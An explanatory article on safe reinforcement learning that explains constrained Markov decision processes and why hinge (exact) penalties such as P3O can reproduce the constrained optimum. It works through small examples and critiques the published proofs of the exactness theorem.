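# Penalty-function reformulation of constrained policy optimization in safe reinforcement learning

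## What is the constrained problem that a penalty replaces?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which represents damage, danger or rule-breaking. The goal is to find the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. This constrained problem is awkward to solve with neural networks, so penalty methods replace the constraint with an extra term in the training loss. The term, called a hinge penalty, is zero while the cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposed P3O, the best-known method of this type.

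Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what the original problem asks for, which is less than the word "safe" suggests.

### Policies, returns and limits

A policy $\pi$ is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a small robot might have to cross a room with patches of dangerous floor. At every time step it earns reward in proportion to its speed, and it incurs a cost of 1 if it is inside a patch. Its fastest route runs straight through the patches, so it cannot maximize reward and minimize cost at the same time. This example combines features from two separate families of tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of simulated tasks. One family has hazard areas that add a cost when the agent enters them, and the other gives more reward for moving faster.

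Two totals describe how well a policy does. The reward return $J_R$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and the cost return $J_C$ is the same sum for costs:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots\big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2C_2+\cdots\big].$$

Here $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at time step $t$, and $\mathbb E_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces (a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run). The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later steps count for less. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, the reward, the cost and a cost limit $d$. The problem is then

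$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy must meet all of them.

Small problems can be solved with linear programming, which finds the optimal policy of a finite CMDP when the model is known, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The linear program optimizes over how often the agent visits each state-action pair, instead of over the policy itself, because both returns are linear in those frequencies. For a robot with continuous sensors and a neural-network policy, these frequencies can't be listed in a table, and the model is usually unknown too. The remaining option is local search, which repeatedly runs the current policy, collects data, and changes the policy a little.

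### What a limit on expected cost promises

The limit applies to an average over episodes (complete runs of the task). In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it is feasible under a limit of 25, even though the cost in one episode out of ten is four times the limit.

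When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean cost also limits how often episodes can be very costly, but only weakly. By Markov's inequality, for example, at most a quarter of episodes can cost four times the mean or more, and at most a tenth can cost ten times the mean or more. The policy just described reaches this bound, since a tenth of its episodes cost ten times its mean. Better optimization cannot strengthen the guarantee.

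Trained policies show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated CPO, the trust-region method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, on PointGoal1, a navigation task with hazards. They used three training runs and evaluated each over 100 episodes. The mean cost was 19, below the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. With only three runs, one could have had a mean above the limit even though the overall mean was below it, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a worst-tenth average more than five times the limit.

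How much this matters depends on what the cost measures. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cumulative budget as natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, where several low-cost runs can make up for one high-cost run. Such a budget is poorly suited to a region that a system must never enter, such as a cliff edge. For that case, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the largest cost along a trajectory. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the threshold. A budget in expectation also doesn't rule out isolated unsafe actions, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check on each action at the moment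 of execution. These are different problems from the CMDP, and a penalty that perfectly reproduces the CMDP's solution will also reproduce this weakness.

The theory usually uses discounted sums. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, however, the algorithms train their value functions on discounted targets, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. A robot that spends one step in forty inside a hazard collects a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but with $\gamma=0.99$ its discounted cost is only about 2.5. A limit of 25 would therefore bind tightly if applied to the undiscounted cost, but would hardly constrain the discounted cost.

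### A problem with one state

Most of what a penalty does is visible in a problem small enough to solve by hand. There is one state and each episode contains one decision. The agent takes a fast action with probability $p$ and a slow action otherwise. The fast action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1; the slow action brings neither. The whole policy is therefore the single number $p$, and

$$J_R=p,\qquad J_C=p,\qquad d=0.2.$$

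The feasible policies are those with $p\le 0.2$, and the best of them is $p=0.2$, with a reward return of 0.2.

The optimal policy is random, as is common in CMDPs. An agent restricted to the same action every time would have to go slow and earn nothing, since always going fast costs 1. Because the limit applies only to expected cost, the optimal policy can take the fast action in one episode out of five, even though each of those episodes costs 1, five times the limit. If the designer wanted at most one episode in twenty to exceed the limit, the best choice would be $p=0.05$.

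### The price of the limit

The Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, $\lambda^*$, is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the cost limit $d$ increases. In the one-state problem, raising $d$ from 0.2 to 0.21 allows $p=0.21$ and raises the best attainable reward by 0.01, so $\lambda^*=1$.

The multiplier enters through the Lagrangian, which puts reward and cost into one expression:

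$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The agent loses $\lambda$ for every unit of cost above the limit and gains $\lambda$ for every unit below it. In the one-state problem, the expression becomes $p-\lambda(p-0.2)$. Increasing $p$ raises this expression if $\lambda$ is below 1 and lowers it if $\lambda$ is above 1. At $\lambda=1$, the right multiplier for this problem, changing $p$ has no effect because the added reward and the added penalty cancel.

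The units of $\lambda^*$ are reward per unit of cost. If the robot's reward counts metres travelled and its cost counts steps inside a hazard, then $\lambda^*=3$ means that raising the limit slightly would increase the best achievable distance at a rate of three metres per extra step allowed. Doubling every reward in the one-state problem would double $\lambda^*$ to 2 without changing the best policy. When the limit does not bind, $\lambda^*$ is zero. With $d=1.5$, for example, the agent can already go fast every time, so loosening the limit would not increase its reward. Designers rarely know $\lambda^*$ in advance, because it depends on the whole task and on the limit. Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ during training to search for it, while a penalty method fixes or schedules its own weight, the penalty factor $\kappa$.

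### Predicting the effect of a change

Local search needs to predict how a change in the policy will alter both returns, preferably without running every candidate. The basic tool is the advantage function. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return when it follows $\pi$ from the start. The advantage is the difference,

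$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

that is, how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. There is one advantage for reward, $A_R$, and one for cost, $A_C$. A positive cost advantage is bad news.

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, connects advantages to returns. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, state it for any bounded reward or cost function $f$. Written out as sums over states and actions, it reads

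$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[J_f(\pi')-J_f(\pi)\big]=\sum_{s} d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a}\pi'(a|s)\,A_f^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. In words: the new policy's gain over the old one equals the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits and the actions that it takes there. The equation is exact however far apart the two policies are.

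The one-state problem makes the check easy. Under the old policy $p$, the fast action has advantage $1-p$ and the slow action $-p$. A new policy $p'$ averages these to $p'(1-p)-(1-p')p=p'-p$, which is the true change in return. (With one decision per episode the factor in front is 1.)

The lemma has a practical defect. It needs the states that the new policy visits, and nobody has run the new policy yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the old policy's states instead, and call the result a surrogate objective. The actions also come from the old policy, so each sample needs a correction, the importance ratio

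$$r(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a|s)},$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the new policy and $\theta_k$ for those of the current one. If the current policy goes fast with probability 0.1 and a candidate would do so with probability 0.2, each fast sample counts twice and each slow sample counts 8/9 times. For cost, the surrogate is

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb E_k\big[r(\theta)\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma},$$

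where $\mathbb E_k$ is the average over the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits and the actions that it takes there. The surrogate for reward has the same form. Each surrogate agrees with the true return at the current policy, both in value and in slope. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore improves the return too, but the agreement gives no hint of how small is small enough.

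With a single state the surrogate is exact, because both policies visit the same state. With two decisions in sequence it can be wrong. Suppose the robot turns into a corridor with probability 0.1 and, once there, drives over a hazard with probability 0.5, so its expected cost is 0.05. A new policy raises both probabilities to 0.9. The true expected cost is now 0.81, but the surrogate gives 0.49 because the old robot seldom entered the corridor, so its data give little weight to what happens there. Under a limit of 0.5, this policy would look feasible. The error is much smaller if the two probabilities rise only to 0.15 and 0.55, where the surrogate gives 0.08 and the true expected cost is 0.0825.

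### Keeping the step small

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions, it is the average, under the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first's probabilities to the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the one-state problem, moving from $p=0.2$ to $p=0.25$ gives a divergence of about 0.007, moving to 0.3 gives about 0.028, and moving to 0.9 gives about 1.15.

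A trust region is the set of policies whose divergence from the current one, averaged over the visited states, is at most some small $\delta$. Trust-region methods maximize the surrogate inside that set and then collect new data. Schulman and colleagues first derived a penalty on the divergence, but the coefficient given by their theory made the steps very small, so they imposed a limit instead. This is the reverse of P3O, which replaces a constraint with a penalty.

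Solving a constrained step at every update is laborious. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a change to the objective itself. Their method, PPO, maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(r(\theta)\,A,\;\text{clip}(r(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the new policy makes that action 20% more likely than before. For a negative advantage it stops rising once the action is 20% less likely. The minimum makes the estimate a pessimistic one: it ignores a large change in the ratio only when that change would make the objective look better.

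Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the surrogate objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. The surrogate with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random. None of these tasks had a cost limit, so the scores measure only reward.

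Clipping only removes an incentive. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that it is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee, and the one-state problem shows why. If training starts at $p=0.2$ with $\epsilon=0.2$ and pursues only reward, the fast samples stop raising $p$ at $p=0.24$, where the fast action has become 20% more likely. The slow samples have negative advantage, so they keep raising $p$ until the slow action has become 20% less likely, at $p=0.36$. The ratio for the fast action is then 1.8, far outside the clipping range, and the cost is nearly twice the limit.

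### Safe during training, or only at the end

The CMDP defines the optimal policy but places no requirement on the policies that the agent tries before reaching it. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) distinguish safe exploration, which requires the constraint to hold throughout training, from safe convergence, which requires it to hold only for the final policy. The literature often conflates these two aims.

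Which aim applies depends on where the learning takes place. Achiam and colleagues describe an industrial arm that learns to assemble a product on a factory floor, where an unsafe trial could wreck the machinery or injure someone nearby. This arm needs safe exploration. If it learns in a simulator instead, its failures harm nobody, and safe convergence is enough. In the one-state problem, two training runs can finish with the same policy, $p=0.2$, after one spends its first thousand episodes at $p=0.1$ and the other at $p=0.9$. The first run takes about 100 fast actions in those episodes, and the second takes about 900.

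Final costs don't show how a method behaved during training, so Belouadah and colleagues report how often it breaks the limit during training, how quickly it returns to feasibility, and how much reward it keeps while doing so. CPO aims to nearly satisfy the limit at every update. An ordinary hinge penalty fits more naturally with safe convergence, since it can start from an infeasible policy and penalizes cost only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

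## Why not simply subtract the cost from the reward?

The oldest kind of penalty needs neither a constraint nor a new algorithm. The designer chooses a weight $w$, subtracts $w$ times the cost from the reward at every step, and trains the agent on the result. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of altering a reward so that the agent learns the intended behaviour. Over a whole run the agent then maximizes

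$$J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi),$$

which is an ordinary problem without constraints, open to any standard method. The limit $d$ has disappeared from it. Subtracting $w(J_C-d)$ instead would not help, since $wd$ is the same for every policy and cannot change which policy is best. The weight has to do the limit's work, and Zhang and colleagues reject the approach largely for this reason: each weight defines a different decision problem, and they know of no theory that relates the weight to the safety of the policy it produces.

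### The one-state problem under a fixed weight

In the one-state problem, the reward and cost returns both equal the probability $p$ of going fast, so the weighted objective is $(1-w)p$. If $w$ is below 1, the best policy is $p=1$, which incurs five times the permitted cost. If $w$ is above 1, the best policy is $p=0$, which is safe but earns nothing. At $w=1$, every policy scores zero, so the learner has no gradient to follow. No weight makes the constrained optimum, $p=0.2$, the unique best policy. Finer tuning doesn't help, because weights of 0.99 and 1.01 lead to opposite policies.

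A fixed weight can do well when a larger task offers many separate trade-offs, provided that the designer can find the right weight. Suppose that each episode contains ten decisions, and that going fast costs 0.1 each time but earns 0.10 at the first decision, 0.09 at the second, and so on down to 0.01 at the tenth. The agent goes fast wherever the reward exceeds $0.1w$. Any weight between 0.8 and 0.9 makes it go fast at only the first two decisions, for a total cost of 0.2, which is exactly the constrained optimum under a limit of 0.2. Under a limit of 0.25, the optimum also goes fast at the third decision half of the time and earns 0.23. No weight makes that policy the only optimal one, and the best feasible policy that a weight does single out earns 0.19. The right interval of weights depends on rewards that the designer may not know, and it changes with the limit. For a limit of 0.5,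 it lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Goals that no reward function captures

Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short argument that the failure extends from $R-wC$ to every fixed reward. An unconstrained decision problem with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. In some CMDPs, however, every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomized one. If the maximizers of some reward were exactly the constrained optima of such a CMDP, one of those optima would have to be deterministic, but none is.

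Using the correct Lagrange multiplier, $w=\lambda^*$, doesn't solve this problem. The constrained optimum is then one of the maximizers, but if that optimum is a random policy, infinitely many other policies tie with it. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks his move uniformly at random, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to play uniformly herself. She needs to do so only because Bob could otherwise change his strategy and exploit her. A fixed weight doesn't change in response to the policy, so it gives the learner no reason to choose the constrained optimum over the policies that tie with it.

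His two-state example also shows that, under a constraint, the best policy can depend on where the agent is likely to start. Without constraints, a single policy would be best from every starting point. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second total that must not fall below zero. Starting in the right state adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should stay there one time in three; if it starts there with probability 0.75, it should stay two times in three. The starts on the right offset the moves from the left in the second total, so fewer starts on the right allow fewer moves. A reward that suits one mix of starts could therefore be wrong for another.

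Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more natural task with the same difficulty. An agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The unconstrained version replaces the requirements with a per-step bonus for each region, while each step at the base earns 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves only half for the regions, and they need two thirds. If either bonus exceeds 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the larger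 bonus. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

A fixed weight lost a small part of the reward in the ten-decision example, but here it cannot specify the task at all. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread because the optimal policies of CMDPs are often random. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the impossibility to a larger class of problems that includes CMDPs, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

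The discussion so far concerns rewards defined on the original states and actions. An agent that also remembers its past costs can do more. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the weights to the state and update them as the agent acts, so that each weight records how far the agent has fallen behind in one region. In the monitoring task, the agent then alternates between always leaving a region and always staying in it. Neither behavior alone satisfies the requirements, but over many periods the share of time in each region averages one third. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks the constraint in the state. It contrasts its bounded reward adjustment with an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, which sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its cost budget. The earlier method aims to keep practically every run within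 the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average.

### Which objections also apply to a penalty on the excess

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using fixed weights anywhere in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. Its objections are that the weighted problem may have a different solution from the constrained one, that weights take a lot of work to tune, and that a weight allows a requirement to be traded for a better objective value. The paper exempts classical penalty methods, which penalize only the violation rather than the whole constraint function. P3O's hinge penalty is one of these methods, but it avoids some of the objections more fully than others.

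Their example of a mismatch is the problem of minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. The solution is the point where $\sin x=\epsilon$. The weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave on this interval, so its minimum always lies at an end. With $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x=1$ breaks the limit, and with $c$ above 1 it is at 0, where none of the allowed $\epsilon$ is used. This is worse than the tie in the one-state problem. For $\epsilon=0.5$, the Lagrange multiplier is about 0.58, and setting $c$ to that value puts the maximum of the weighted sum, about 1.15, at the constrained optimum, although the sum is meant to be minimized.

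A CMDP avoids this worse failure as long as the agent may use any random policy, because the constrained optimum is then at least among the maximizers at $\lambda^*$. But designers don't always want random policies, because, as Szepesvári notes, random decisions are hard to account for and explain, for instance in autonomous driving. Suppose the one-state agent also has a medium action with a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2, and must take the same action every time. Under the limit of 0.2, medium is now the best choice. With a fixed weight, it beats slow only if $w$ is below 0.5 and beats fast only if $w$ is above 1.125, so no weight makes it the best choice. A penalty on the excess does so with any factor above 1.125, because medium incurs no penalty.

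A more practical complaint is that the weight can take many training runs to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its connections active. A search by repeated halving needed seven full training runs to find a weight that brought the share within one percentage point of the target. The example is little help in judging lost performance, however, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, even with only a quarter of the connections active. In another experiment, a linear classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights from 0 to 100 hit the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one tried, 2.15, overshot to 75% while accuracy fell from 99.5% to 74%. A learned multiplier settled at 1.83 and met the target with 84% accuracy, and it did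 so for 15 of 20 step sizes. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a finer search might find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, so the result is evidence that the usable range is narrow but doesn't show whether it is empty.

A hinge penalty has some of the same difficulty. Its factor only has to be large enough, so many values work rather than a single correct weight. But how large is enough still depends on the unknown exchange rate between reward and cost.

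The remaining objection is that a weighted sum contains no limit, so nobody can check the trained model against one, and a designer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a language model that should never give an unsafe answer but ends up giving a few in return for slightly more helpful ones. A hinge penalty keeps the limit $d$ in the loss, so anyone can compare it with the measured cost. But in the original one-state problem, a hinge penalty with a factor below 1 still makes $p=1$ the best policy, so a designer can also quietly weaken this requirement by lowering the factor. For a preference with no clear threshold, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a simple weight may describe the problem better than a constraint.

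### When the aim is never to fail

Some requirements permit no failures. For example, a robot should never drive off a ledge. A plain penalty in the reward can be enough to enforce such requirements. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study a system that receives a penalty $q$ when it enters a failure state, which ends the run. They prove that if $q$ exceeds some finite threshold $q^*$, every optimal controller of the penalized problem avoids failure and is also optimal for the constrained task.

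The theorem rests on several conditions. The dynamics are deterministic, the reward is bounded, and the system starts in its viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel failure is inevitable, and it must arrive within some fixed number of steps $T$, whatever the controller does. A system that leaves the kernel can therefore collect reward for only a limited time before it pays. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

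$$q^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return from any state in the kernel under the best safe control. The bracket measures what the system could gain by leaving. The factor in front compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives. If failure can take 100 steps, the factor is about 2.7 for $\gamma=0.99$ but about 38,000 for $\gamma=0.9$. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise applying the penalty at the earliest state from which failure is certain, rather than at the failure itself.

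The penalty needed also depends on the reward. In a simplified satellite model, the satellite fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. With a reward only for the exact target state, any positive penalty sufficed. With a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the satellite could earn reward on a path where failure was already unavoidable, and the penalty had to reach 111. A reward that discouraged high speed and use of the thruster required a penalty of 136.

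The penalty works here because the permitted risk is zero. The requirement then rules out certain paths entirely, and inside the viability kernel the task becomes an ordinary problem with a deterministic optimum. The same happens in the one-state problem if its limit is lowered to $d=0$, since every weight above 1 then gives the correct answer, $p=0$. When costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, all cost is excess cost, so the linear and hinge penalties are identical.

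The earlier problem returns if any risk is allowed. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a small permitted risk in which the best controller takes the dangerous action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes that controller optimal, and at that penalty every other probability of taking the action is optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. But their argument is about a fixed penalty for each failure and does not cover a penalty that starts only when the expected cost exceeds the limit.

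Even for zero risk, the conditions exclude many practical systems. In continuous time, smooth dynamics violate the bound on the time to failure, although the authors argue that such models are often unrealistic close to failure. They expect the result to extend to random disturbances if some controller can keep the system safe against all of them. If none can, zero risk is unattainable and the designer needs a risk limit above zero. Very large penalties can also hamper exploration and make the problem numerically difficult. The proof uses exact values for each state, whereas a neural network's estimates for safe and unsafe states affect one another. Whether a finite penalty suffices for a neural network controller is an open question.

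## When does a finite penalty give exactly the constrained optimum?

The hinge penalty turns the constrained problem into a single objective,

$$P_\kappa(\pi)=J_R(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi)-d\big),$$

in which $\kappa$ is the penalty factor. A feasible policy pays nothing and keeps its full reward return, while an infeasible one loses $\kappa$ for each unit of excess. If there are several costs, each has its own hinge and the penalties add up. Other names for the same function are the $\ell_1$ penalty and the ReLU penalty.

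In the one-state problem, the objective is $p-\kappa\max(0,p-0.2)$, where $p$ is the probability of going fast. Its slope is 1 below the limit of $p=0.2$ and $1-\kappa$ above it. If $\kappa$ is greater than 1, the slope above the limit is negative, so $p=0.2$ is the unique best policy. No fixed weight on the whole cost could make it so. Always going fast scores 0.192 with $\kappa=1.01$ and −7 with $\kappa=10$, but $p=0.2$ is the best policy in both cases, with a score of 0.2.

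A hinge penalty can give exactly the constrained optimum with a finite factor $\kappa$ because its slope jumps from 0 to $\kappa$ at the cost limit. At the constrained optimum, the reward is usually still rising at a rate of $\lambda^*$ per unit of cost, so the penalty must offset that rise to keep the agent from exceeding the limit. The hinge can do this when $\lambda^*$ is between 0 and $\kappa$. A penalty on the square of the excess has zero slope at the limit, so with a finite factor the agent exceeds the limit slightly.

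A penalty is exact if, at some finite penalty factor, optimizing the penalized objective without constraints gives the constrained optimum. The idea comes from nonlinear programming, where Willard Zangwill studied such penalties in 1967 and Han and Mangasarian developed the theory in 1979. Zhang and colleagues believe that P3O was the first method to use an exact penalty in constrained policy optimization.

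### The theorem behind P3O

The theorem concerns an update from the current policy $\pi_k$ to a new policy $\pi_\theta$. Zhang and colleagues write the two losses with importance ratios and advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. By the performance difference lemma, these losses are

$$\mathcal L_R(\theta)=-(1-\gamma)\big[J_R(\pi_\theta)-J_R(\pi_k)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{C_i}(\theta)=(1-\gamma)\big[J_{C_i}(\pi_\theta)-d_i\big].$$

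Minimizing $\mathcal L_R$ while keeping every $\mathcal L_{C_i}$ at or below zero is therefore the original CMDP, with reward and cost both scaled by $1-\gamma$. The scaling cancels when one is divided by the other, so the Lagrange multipliers are also those of the CMDP. The penalized version is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_R(\theta)+\kappa\sum_i\max\big(0,\mathcal L_{C_i}(\theta)\big).$$

Let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the multiplier of cost $i$ at the constrained optimum. According to the theorem, the penalized and constrained problems have the same set of optimal solutions whenever $\kappa\ge\max_i\bar\lambda_i$. The same penalty factor $\kappa$ applies to every cost, so the constraint with the largest multiplier determines how large $\kappa$ must be.

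In practice, P3O trains on the old policy's states, so exactness there would mean agreement with the constrained surrogate problem, errors included.

### The proof, step by step

Write $\bar\theta$ for the constrained optimum and $Q(\theta)$ for the penalized loss. Let $\Lambda(\theta)$ be the Lagrangian, which adds to the reward loss each cost loss times its multiplier, with no hinge. The first half of the proof aims to show that $\bar\theta$ also solves the penalized problem. For any $\theta$,

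$$Q(\theta)\;\ge\;\Lambda(\theta)\;\ge\;\Lambda(\bar\theta)\;=\;Q(\bar\theta).$$

The first inequality holds for each cost separately. If a cost is above its limit, the hinge penalty is $\kappa$ per unit of excess, and the Lagrangian penalty per unit is the multiplier, which is at most $\kappa$. If the cost is below its limit, the hinge penalty is zero and the Lagrangian penalty is zero or negative.

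The proof depends on the second inequality, which requires $\bar\theta$ to minimize the Lagrangian over all parameters. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\bar\theta$ satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, and then treat it as a minimizer. But these conditions only guarantee that the Lagrangian is flat at $\bar\theta$. A flat point is a global minimum if the problem is convex, but otherwise it may be a local minimum or even a maximum.

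The final equality uses complementary slackness, the KKT condition that each constraint either has a multiplier of zero or holds with equality. Every product $\bar\lambda_i\mathcal L_{C_i}(\bar\theta)$ is therefore zero. The hinges at $\bar\theta$ are also zero because $\bar\theta$ is feasible, so both sides equal $\mathcal L_R(\bar\theta)$.

The second half of the proof aims to show that a solution $\tilde\theta$ of the penalized problem also solves the constrained one. If $\tilde\theta$ is feasible, its penalty is zero and no feasible point has a lower loss, so it solves the constrained problem. If $\tilde\theta$ is infeasible, the same chain of inequalities shows that the penalized loss of $\bar\theta$ is no higher than that of $\tilde\theta$. This is consistent with $\tilde\theta$ being a minimizer, because two minimizers can have equal penalized losses, but Zhang and colleagues treat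 it as a contradiction.

### Why the factor must exceed the multiplier

Such ties occur in the problem of minimizing $-x$ subject to $x\le0$, which has solution $x=0$ and multiplier 1. With $\kappa=1$, the penalized loss is $-x$ for negative $x$ and zero for every other $x$, so the solution ties with every positive $x$. The one-state problem also has ties at $\kappa=1$, where every $p$ from 0.2 to 1 scores 0.2.

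A penalty coefficient $\kappa$ equal to the multiplier $\lambda^*$ is sometimes large enough to give exactly the constrained optimum. If the task is to minimize $(x-1)^2$ subject to $x\le0$, the multiplier is 2, and with $\kappa=2$ the penalized loss for $x>0$ is $x^2+1$. This exceeds the loss of 1 at $x=0$, so no infeasible point ties with the optimum. CMDPs lack this curvature. In a finite CMDP where only a randomized policy is optimal, some of the policies that tie with it under a fixed weight of $\lambda^*$ exceed the limit. Setting $\kappa=\lambda^*$ therefore does not rule out infeasible solutions in the typical constrained problem.

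The repair is to require $\kappa>\lambda^*$, as Milosevic and colleagues do in an appendix. They maximize a concave function $f$ subject to $g(x)\le b$, where $g$ is convex, both functions are differentiable, and $x$ ranges over a compact set with a non-empty interior. For an infeasible point $\bar x$ and a constrained optimum $x^*$, they have

$$f(\bar x)-\kappa\big(g(\bar x)-b\big)\;<\;f(\bar x)-\lambda^*\big(g(\bar x)-b\big)\;\le\;f(x^*).$$

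The first inequality is strict because the excess is positive and $\kappa$ is larger than $\lambda^*$. The second holds because convexity ensures that $x^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian. Therefore, no infeasible point can tie with the optimum.

They also assume Slater's condition, which requires that some point satisfy the constraint strictly. This guarantees a finite multiplier. Without it, there may be no finite penalty factor that is large enough. For example, if the task is to maximize $x$ subject to $x^2\le0$, only $x=0$ is feasible, but the penalized objective $x-\kappa x^2$ has its maximum at $x=1/(2\kappa)$, which is above zero for every finite $\kappa$.

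Some papers still use the original, non-strict condition. The main-text theorem in Milosevic and colleagues allows $\kappa$ to equal the multiplier, although it relies on an appendix result that requires $\kappa$ to be strictly larger. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for safe autonomous driving, states the same non-strict condition for arbitrary functions, without assuming convexity or giving a proof. It applies the condition to a method that puts a hinge on the predicted cost in each state instead of on the average over states. Such a problem has infinitely many multipliers, and the theorem applies only if one finite factor is at least as large as all of them.

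Allowing the penalty factor to equal the multiplier is a small flaw, because a designer is unlikely to pick exactly that unknown value. The missing convexity assumption is more serious, because without convexity the penalty factor may need to be far larger than the multiplier.

### When the multiplier is too small

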